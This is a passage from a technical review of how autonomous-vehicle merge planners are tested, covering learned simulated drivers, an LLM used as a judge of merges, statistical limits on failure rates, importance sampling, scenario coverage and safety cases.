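None of the three tests in the table reaches normal highway speed. SMART-Merge's first set includes traffic at 10 to 120 km/h, but the paper reports only one success rate for all 160 cases, so the number of fast merges is unknown. Speed matters because a car braking at 6 m/s² stops within 4 metres from 6.6 m/s but needs 52 metres from 25 m/s.

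### Drivers learned from recordings

A learned driver can respond to the ego vehicle without a hand-written rule. The main evidence that this improves realism comes from general driving. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced IDM drivers with a neural network trained on recordings. To limit computation, the network drives only the cars most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, while the rest replay their recorded paths.

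The learned driver model reproduced the times to collision in the recordings more closely than the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) did. On a measure where zero is a perfect match, the learned model scored 0.0149 and IDM scored 0.0615. The learned drivers also followed almost as wide a variety of paths as real drivers, while IDM drivers varied less.

The same planner had a collision rate of 2.33 percent among IDM drivers and 1.45 percent among learned ones, even though IDM is designed to avoid collisions. Peng and colleagues explain that IDM drivers consider only the car in front, so they react late to anything coming from the side, such as a merging car.

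In the same tests, 4.79 percent of the learned drivers left the road, compared with none of the IDM cars. The rate for the recorded cars was 4.36 percent, so much of the learned drivers' rate may reflect errors in the maps or tracking, or how people drive and park.

*Bench4Merge* tests merging among simulated drivers trained on recorded traffic. Wang and colleagues took more than 50,000 starting situations from recordings of congested Chinese roads. They trained the drivers on 570,000 short samples from four sources, choosing cars that were moving at 1 to 5 m/s and were within 10 metres of the car ahead. The network takes one second of movement as input and predicts the next four. These drivers can shift sideways within their lane as well as change speed, whereas the basic IDM controls only speed.

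Training a network to minimise its average error can produce simulated drivers whose behaviour is a blend of what real drivers do. If half of real drivers yield and half hold their speed, the prediction with the lowest average error is a driver who half yields. To avoid this, the researchers labelled each driver as "friendly", "offensive" or a long vehicle. They labelled drivers "offensive" if nobody cut in on them during the recording. This definition is doubtful because it also covers polite drivers who never met anyone trying to merge.

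The simulated drivers kept realistic distances. Offensive drivers stayed an average of 3.82 metres from the car ahead, compared with 4.07 in the recordings, and friendly drivers stayed 5.81 metres away, compared with 5.35. Their speed control was much less realistic. They drove 19 to 27 percent more slowly than the real cars, and their acceleration varied about 4 to 16 times as much. Such erratic traffic could open gaps that real traffic would not, or close them without warning.

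This matters for interpreting the planner's results:

| Traffic | Success rate | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| IDM drivers | 85% | 5.96 |
| Learned drivers, high density | 55% | 4.99 |
| Learned drivers, medium density | 35% | 3.48 |
| Learned drivers, lower density | 50% | 4.42 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that rule-based traffic is too simple. They may be right, but the jerky speed control could also explain part of the drop from 85 percent. The planner did best at the highest density, which is surprising if density makes merging harder. All four rates are multiples of 5 percent, which suggests 20 runs per row. If so, the differences between the three densities could easily be chance, though the drop is probably too large to be explained that way.

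### A language model as the judge

The scores in the last column come from DeepSeek-R1, a large language model. Wang and colleagues give it a written summary of each merge that includes the times, speeds, distances and changes in acceleration, and states whether the passenger is in a hurry or relaxed. The model returns a score out of 10 and suggested improvements.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to fix the relative importance of speed, comfort and safety in advance. To check the scores, the researchers asked ten experts, working in pairs, to rate 100 merges. The model's scores correlated with each pair's average at 0.81 to 0.99, about as closely as the two experts agreed with each other, and typically differed from the experts' scores by a little over one point.

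This shows that the model scores such a summary much as an expert does. But the experts worked from the same summaries, so their agreement with the model doesn't establish that a high score means a safe merge. Nobody compared the scores with later crashes or with the opinions of the drivers who had to make room.

The instructions also determine much of the model's judgement in advance. In the published example, they include the guidance that coming within 6 metres of another vehicle can be dangerous and that merging early is proactive. A car 4.7 metres long needs a gap of almost 17 metres to stay 6 metres from the cars ahead and behind, but the average gap in the recordings was between 4 and 6.5 metres. Nearly every true forced merge in this traffic could therefore count as dangerous, even though a car at the example's speed takes more than two seconds to travel 6 metres.

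The same summary gives a time of 8.83 seconds and an average speed of 2.53 m/s for a 20-metre stretch, but a car would cover about 22 metres at that speed in that time. The model's published reply uses both figures without mentioning the mismatch. It also recommends staying at least 7 metres from the car ahead, a figure that is not in the instructions.

Small changes in wording can affect the score more than changes in the driving. Changing "hurry" to "relax" with the same data raised the overall score from 6.7 to 7.8. Moving the merge 15 metres earlier and cutting its duration from 8.83 to 7 seconds raised it by only 0.5. The faster merge also scored higher for comfort, although the jerk figures were the same for both merges.

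Wang and colleagues used the scores to compare five planners in high-density traffic, with 100 runs each. A planner trained by reinforcement learning came first but changed speed too sharply, and one trained to imitate human drivers came last despite being quick. The model's most common comment on the optimisation-based planners was that they should be more aware of other cars. These comments are useful to engineers looking for faults, but the underlying measurements are more dependable for ranking planners. In the table of traffic types, the four rows rank in the same order by score as by success rate.

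### When the traffic is unfamiliar

A learned planner can do well because it has adapted to the drivers it trained with. Lubars, Gupta and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging* (2020). They trained planners in simulated traffic and ran each test 4,000 times. In familiar traffic, the learned planners crashed in fewer than 1 percent of runs. The researchers then changed only the spacing or speed of the other cars.

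| Trained in | Tested in | Crashes, learned planner | Crashes, combined planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars 1.8 to 2.6 s apart at 7 m/s | 1.2 to 2.0 s apart at 7 m/s | 21.2% | 0.175% |
| Cars 1.8 to 2.6 s apart at 7 m/s | 2.4 to 3.2 s apart at 7 m/s | 1.025% | 0.05% |
| Cars 1.2 to 2.0 s apart at 11 m/s | 1.2 to 2.0 s apart at 7 m/s | 85.1% | 0% |
| Cars 1.2 to 2.0 s apart at 11 m/s | 1.2 to 2.0 s apart at 15 m/s | 18.8% | 0% |

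Slowing the traffic from 11 to 7 m/s made the planner crash in most runs, even though the simulated drivers braked to avoid collisions when they could. The planner had apparently learned when to enter traffic moving at 11 m/s rather than how to judge a gap.

The combined planner let the learned planner drive but checked its intended path against a conventional predict-then-plan controller, which took over when the path looked unsafe. The conventional controller did not crash in any of these tests. However, Lubars and colleagues had chosen its settings from hundreds of candidates partly because they gave a perfect merge rate, so its record is less impressive than it looks. The safety check was also lenient, since it allowed the car to come within 0.1 metres of another.

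The experiment is too old to show how badly current learned planners cope with new traffic. In the Hunan University tests, PPO crashed most often at the density it had trained in, so a change of density does not always hurt learned planners. The later Michigan planner still merged every time when it was moved from highD recordings to CARLA without retraining or new settings. The CARLA runs were its test on unfamiliar traffic, because its neural network had trained on highD data.

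Newer benchmarks test unfamiliar situations more deliberately. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses interPlan, a set of 335 driving scenes altered to differ from the training data. The simulated traffic is still reactive and rule-based, so the test covers new scenes more than new kinds of driver.

The drop from 85 percent in *Bench4Merge* may be a newer case of the problem that Lubars and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the planner for the learned traffic. If they did not, the planner may have failed because the simulated drivers were unfamiliar, even if those drivers were no harder to merge with. Training one copy of the planner in each kind of traffic and testing both copies in both kinds would separate the effect of unfamiliar traffic from that of harder traffic.

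## What a perfect score proves about safety on the road

A planner that fails one merge in 100 has a 20 percent chance of completing 160 test merges without a failure. SMART-Merge's perfect score in its 160 cases is therefore strong evidence that it fails fewer than one merge in ten under the same conditions, but weak evidence against failures that happen once in several hundred merges. A large fleet may make thousands of merges a day on public roads, so failures that rare could still happen daily.

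### How high the failure rate could still be

Let p be the probability that a run fails and n the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a planner completes all n test runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. A planner with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. The actual failure rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero.

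| Test | Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a perfect score if 1 merge in 100 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues, on-ramp (collisions only) | 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| SMART-Merge, varied density | 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| Michigan planner, filmed German merges | 75 | 3.9% | 47% |
| SMART-Merge, recorded traffic | 160 | 1.9% | 20% |
| Michigan planner, CARLA | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |

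To show that a planner fails fewer than one merge in 100,000, researchers need about 300,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, they need about 474,000 in total.

Simulators can supply that many runs. At SMART-Merge's average of 13.24 seconds per merge, a computer running in real time would take 46 days to simulate 300,000 merges, and fifty computers would take less than a day.

One failure in 100,000 merges may still be too many if the failures are crashes. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* puts the average American driver's crash rate at about 1.9 per million miles. If a merge covers a quarter of a mile and is no riskier than other driving, that is one crash in about 2.1 million merges. Showing with 95% confidence that a planner does at least as well would take about 6.3 million merges without a crash. Merging is probably riskier than average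 driving, so human drivers may crash more often per merge than this estimate, and fewer test runs might be enough.

The required numbers are much harder to reach on real roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

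### Runs that repeat each other

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Running the same case twice in a simulator with no randomness gives the same result, so the second run adds no evidence. Similar cases add less evidence than the formula assumes.

SMART-Merge's 160 cases came from only eight on-ramps. If success depended only on the shape of the ramp, the 160 successes would amount to eight independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 31 percent of ramps instead of 1.9 percent of merges. The true limit is presumably somewhere in between, because speeds and traffic also varied. The Michigan planner's 75 filmed merges have a similar weakness, since they all took place at one spot within about half an hour.

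Statisticians who assess safety-critical software think the assumption that tests are independent needs to be justified. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that at least some doubt about this assumption is often warranted. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call independence "only approximate, at best" for a car's successive decisions, because one decision affects the next. A merge test avoids part of this problem by counting whole merges instead of the 130 or so plans within each one.

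Tuning a planner on its test cases also weakens the evidence. If the planner fails the 120th of 160 cases and engineers correct the fault, a perfect score on the same 160 shows that the correction worked on those cases, but it is weaker evidence of safety than a perfect score on 160 new ones.

Choosing the best of many versions has a similar effect. A planner that fails 1.9 percent of merges has about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score in 160 runs. If engineers try 20 such versions and the results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Researchers can avoid both problems by setting aside test cases that nobody uses until the planner is finished.

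### Test traffic and real traffic

The limit applies only to the mixture of cases in the test. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the overall failure rate as

θ = θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + … + θₙwₙ,

where θ₁ is the failure rate in the first type of situation and w₁ is that situation's share of real driving. A test can measure the failure rates, but the shares have to come from data about the road.

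In SMART-Merge's second set of 50 cases, Mohammadnejad and colleagues increased the headway from 0.25 to 3 seconds. If the steps were even, only about ten cases had headways below 0.8 seconds. Even with no failures in ten runs, the true failure rate at those headways could be as high as 26 percent. If half of a car's real merges were in traffic that tight, it could fail in 13 percent of all its merges, even if it never failed elsewhere.

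Their 160 cases are closer to a sample of real merges, because the researchers drew the speeds, spacings and starting conditions from statistics on recorded traffic. But they made each driver friendly or aggressive at random, and real drivers may not be divided that way. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator, argues more generally that crash rates from predefined scenarios are unreliable because the mix of scenarios differs from that in real traffic.

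Even a perfect sample of human traffic might misrepresent the traffic around a self-driving car, because people may drive differently near one. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) uses data that Waymo's cars recorded on public roads. When drivers cut in, the typical gap was 7.58 metres ahead of a self-driving car and 9.57 metres ahead of a human-driven one. Common traffic simulators base their gaps only on human traffic, so they would underestimate how often and how closely drivers cut in on a self-driving car.

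The finding is about drivers moving in front of a self-driving car, so it does not show how drivers respond when the self-driving car merges. But together with the Delft experiment, it gives more reason to doubt that they would treat a merging self-driving car like any other car.

### Whether one planner really crashes less

Small collision counts also make it hard to tell planners apart. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would split the collisions between two planners at least as unevenly as in the experiment. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5 percent.

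In the on-ramp test by Mustafa and colleagues, the single-forecast planner collided in 4 of 20 runs and the probing planner in none. If four collisions fell at random among the 40 runs, the chance that all of them would belong to the same planner is

2 × (20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) × (17/37) = 0.11.

The last-plan version collided five times, which gives a p-value of 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers compared the probing planner with four others, and each comparison made it more likely that a striking difference would appear by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.0125. The p-value is well above that, so the difference could still be due to luck.

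The four other planners together had 14 collisions in 80 runs, while the probing planner had none in 20, a difference with a p-value of about 0.07. The probing planner may well be safer, and the researchers have a plausible explanation for why. But its 20 runs without a collision are also compatible with a collision rate of 13.9 percent, close to the 15 percent recorded for the fixed-odds version.

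In the dense-traffic tests by Li and colleagues at Hunan University, the lattice planner had about five collisions in 400 runs and the constrained planner had about one. The p-value is about 0.22, so this difference could easily be due to chance. If the true collision rates were 1.25 and 0.25 percent, researchers would need about 1,200 runs per planner for an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference.

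The study ran each planner about 1,200 times across three traffic densities. The lattice planner collided about 20 times and the constrained planner about five. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4 percent of the time, so the constrained planner was very probably safer in this simulator. But more than half of the lattice planner's collisions happened in light traffic, so the combined result does not show how large the difference is in dense traffic.

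### Searching for failures

If failures are rare, testers can look for them instead of waiting for them to happen. A search program finds the runs that came close to failing, makes them harder by changing the traffic or starting positions, and tries again.

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes Foresee, a tool that searches for failures near the moments it predicts to be risky. Across two driving systems, it found failures at a rate 129 percent higher than random testing and 38 percent higher than another search tool. It also found more kinds of failure, and the most common were sideways collisions with other vehicles.

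This is useful for improving a planner, but the number of failures found does not measure how often they would happen on the road. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of IBM software in which more than 60 percent of faults would each have caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults could improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

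They also show mathematically that targeted testing does not always find faults sooner. For example, if a planner's only fault makes it fail in 0.1 percent of real merges, a thousand merges sampled at random from real traffic have a 63 percent chance of exposing it. A tester could instead divide the thousand runs equally among 50 types of merge, with 20 runs for each.

If the fault affects a rare type that makes up 0.5 percent of real merges, the planner fails in 20 percent of merges of that type, and the 20 runs have a 99 percent chance of exposing it. If it affects a common type that makes up half of all merges, the planner fails in only 0.2 percent of merges of that type, and the chance falls to 4 percent. Testers need random runs as well as targeted ones because they do not know beforehand which types have faults.

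### Making dangerous traffic common

Another method, called importance sampling, makes dangerous situations more frequent in the test and then corrects for the change. Researchers have used versions of it for self-driving cars. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), an early example, aimed to estimate the probability that a measure of safety falls below a threshold in standard traffic.

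Imagine that the driver behind the gap speeds up to close it in one merge out of 10,000, and that a planner crashes in half of those merges and never otherwise. The true crash rate is one in 20,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no crash. If testers make the driver speed up in half of the runs, 1,000 runs produce about 250 crashes. They then multiply each crash by a weight,

real probability / test probability = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.

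The 250 crashes count as 0.05 of a crash in 1,000 runs, which gives the correct rate of one in 20,000.

Real traffic is harder to handle because many cars make decisions several times a second. Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to choose when a nearby car should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Most of the time, that car, like the others, followed behaviour learned from recorded driving. To make training possible, the researchers discarded the moments when no crash was close, which made up more than 99 percent of the data in their basic test.

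The basic test was a 400-metre drive on a simulated two-lane highway. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in natural traffic and about once in 312 in the more dangerous traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment.

Estimating the crash rate to within 30 percent took about 190 million tests in natural traffic but an average of 91,000 in the dangerous traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a simulated roundabout, where the number of tests fell from 8.9 million to 3,760.

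The agreement is convincing but not exact. At the reported rate, the 234 million natural-traffic tests used for comparison contained only about 37 crashes, so a moderate error in the weighted estimate could go unnoticed.

The researchers also put a real car on two test tracks, where its software reacted to virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after about 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban track. They calculated that with natural traffic they would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track.

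The method would also suit forced merges, though these drives did not include any. A tester could make uncooperative drivers, hard braking or very short gaps more common, but would then need to weight collisions and missed merges by how often real drivers behave that way.

### How the estimate depends on the traffic model

Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests needed, but it cannot correct a wrong assumption about real traffic. If testers assume that the driver in the example speeds up in one merge out of 10,000, but the real rate is one in 1,000, their estimated crash rate will be ten times too low no matter how many tests they run.

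The test traffic must also be able to produce every kind of crash possible in real traffic. If the simulated drivers never brake hard just after a merge, no weighting will recover the crashes that such braking would cause. When Feng and colleagues trained their network only on the traffic it was currently generating, the final estimate of the crash rate was too low, even though crashes became more frequent during training. They avoided this underestimate by keeping the method of generating training traffic fixed.

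Rare behaviour is especially hard to model because there is so little data on it. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares two ways of modelling random variation in driving. A Gaussian (bell curve) model, in which large departures from normal behaviour are extremely rare, significantly underestimated crash rates. A model in which such departures were more common produced crash rates consistent with real-world data.

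*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) likewise warns that simulated traffic can look realistic and still have the wrong number of dangerous events. It adjusts how often simulated drivers make various errors until the crash types match real statistics, assuming that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. That is reasonable when one error is enough to cause a crash, but less so when two drivers have to make a mistake at the same time, because doubling the frequency of two independent errors would quadruple those crashes.

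Zhao and colleagues add that most rare-event estimates cover particular types of situation, whereas the risk to the public depends on all the situations a car will encounter. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar methods, but they say the large number of variables in traffic scenarios is a key limitation.

Researchers can check a simulator against the road, but only as precisely as their road data allow. In an invented example, Zhao and colleagues compare 500 road tests containing 17 near misses (3.4 percent) with 2,000 simulated tests containing 45 (2.25 percent). They want 95 percent confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but they calculate only 83 percent, so the simulator fails the check.

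After the simulator was improved until it passed, 50,000 more simulated tests gave a near-miss rate of 2.83 percent, give or take 0.15 points. That margin applies only to the simulator, and the rate from the 500 road tests is still uncertain by about 1.6 points either way. The crash rate is even more uncertain, because 500 road tests will usually include no crashes.

### Coverage and unlisted hazards

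Companies often organise testing by scenario instead of by crash rate. They list the situations a car should handle, vary the details and record which combinations they have tested. The share they have tested is called coverage. ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, gives a framework for evaluating safety this way.

Foretellix's *Ego Merge At Highway evaluation scenario* is an entry in a commercial scenario library. Its only coverage item is the ego vehicle's starting speed, divided into 10 mph bands from 0 to 160 mph. The entry also records the lowest, average and highest speed, the strongest acceleration and braking, and the duration. Its listed measurements do not include gap size or traffic density.

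One run in each of the 16 speed bands would give complete coverage of that item, although the highest bands are hardly relevant to a real ramp. Even if the 16 runs were a random sample of real merges, success in all of them would still allow a failure rate of up to 17 percent. Zhao and colleagues criticize coverage in general for the same reason. It shows which situations a tester has tried but not how much risk remains, so the tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

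Coverage would be more informative if it included difficulty. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) grades scenarios by the evasive action they require. When another vehicle cuts in, the scenario is low-risk if the tested car must brake at 0.27 to 1.96 m/s², medium-risk up to 4.41 and high-risk up to 7.06. Scenarios that require harder braking count as infeasible.

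A forced-merge study could grade its cases in a similar way, for example by how much another driver would have to slow down to make a usable gap. Readers could then see whether 160 successes included 100 difficult merges or only five. Impossible merges would also need their own category, since declining one is the right decision.

No list of scenarios covers hazards that its writers did not think of. A forced-merge test usually varies the speed and spacing of a few cars, but a real merge may involve a motorcycle between lanes, a ladder on the road, a police officer directing traffic or a closed ramp, as in Waymo's recall. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests vary the road layout and the movement of other vehicles, but not conditions such as the weather.

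Driving on public roads can expose such hazards, and a large fleet merges often enough to encounter fairly rare ones. A thousand cars that each merge ten times a day would complete 300,000 merges in 30 days. But those merges would support the limit of one failure in 100,000 only if the company recorded every failure and the software stayed much the same throughout. A low crash rate per mile is weak evidence of safe merging, because cars spend most of their miles doing other things.

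### Perfect sensors

In most planner tests, the simulator tells the planner exactly where every car is and how fast it is moving. This helps researchers compare planners, since detection errors cannot affect the result, but it also removes a source of danger that a real car always has. Mohammadnejad and colleagues leave sensor noise, uncertainty about the car's own position and motion, and prediction errors to future work.

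Small sensor errors can matter in a tight merge. In the earlier example of a merge 15 metres ahead of a car that is 5 metres per second faster, the required deceleration is 0.83 m/s². If the sensors underestimate that car's speed by 2 metres per second, the planner calculates only 0.3 m/s², just over a third of the true value.

Missed detections are more serious. If a car's sensors miss a vehicle beside it in one of every 10,000 merges, the resulting crashes will never appear in a planner-only test, even one with 300,000 runs. The track tests by Feng and colleagues have a similar gap because they put a real car in virtual traffic, so the car's sensors had no physical vehicles to detect.

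Testers can add realistic sensor errors to a simulation, or give the driving system simulated camera images and laser measurements instead of exact positions. Either change would make the test more relevant to real driving, but the cause of a failure would be harder to find. Running the same cases with perfect and imperfect sensing would show how many failures come from the planner alone.

### One item in a safety argument

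Developers combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. Salako and Muhammad summarise the main standards behind such arguments. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the system is not capable enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to artificial intelligence. UL 4600 gives a structure for examining the evidence behind a claim that an autonomous vehicle is safe.

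A forced-merge test fits best under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction. For example, a planner may be working as designed when it wrongly predicts that a driver will yield. The test provides little evidence about how the vehicle would handle a failed radar or a computer that restarts on the ramp, unless researchers deliberately introduce those faults.

What the argument can support also depends on how detailed the records are. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that can either allow a car's planned move or intervene. On a ramp, an unnecessary intervention might leave the car stranded, while a failure to intervene might let it cut in front of a lorry. They show that when records count failures without distinguishing these errors, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A merge success rate that counts collisions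 and missed merges together also leaves out which kind of failure occurred.

Other evidence can reduce the number of clean runs needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with a limited statement of what assessors already have good reason to believe. When several possibilities fit that statement, the method assumes the least favourable one.

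For example, assessors may be 90 percent confident before testing that a planner fails no more than one merge in a million. They want to be 95 percent confident that it fails no more than one in 100,000. In the least favourable case, there is a 90 percent chance that the failure rate is exactly one in a million and a 10 percent chance that it is just above one in 100,000. The odds in the planner's favour are 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each clean run improves them slightly, and the number needed is about

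ln(19/9) / (0.00001 − 0.000001) = 83,000.

This is little more than a quarter of the 300,000 runs needed without prior evidence. If the assessors start with only 50 percent confidence, they need about 327,000 runs, so weak prior evidence doesn't reduce the number. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly finds that this approach could make the required testing feasible when confidence is already fairly high.

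Justifying the 90 percent is the difficult part. It could come from analysis of the software, tests of the sensors, or the record of an earlier, very similar planner. The assessors cannot take it from the merge runs, because that would count the same evidence twice.
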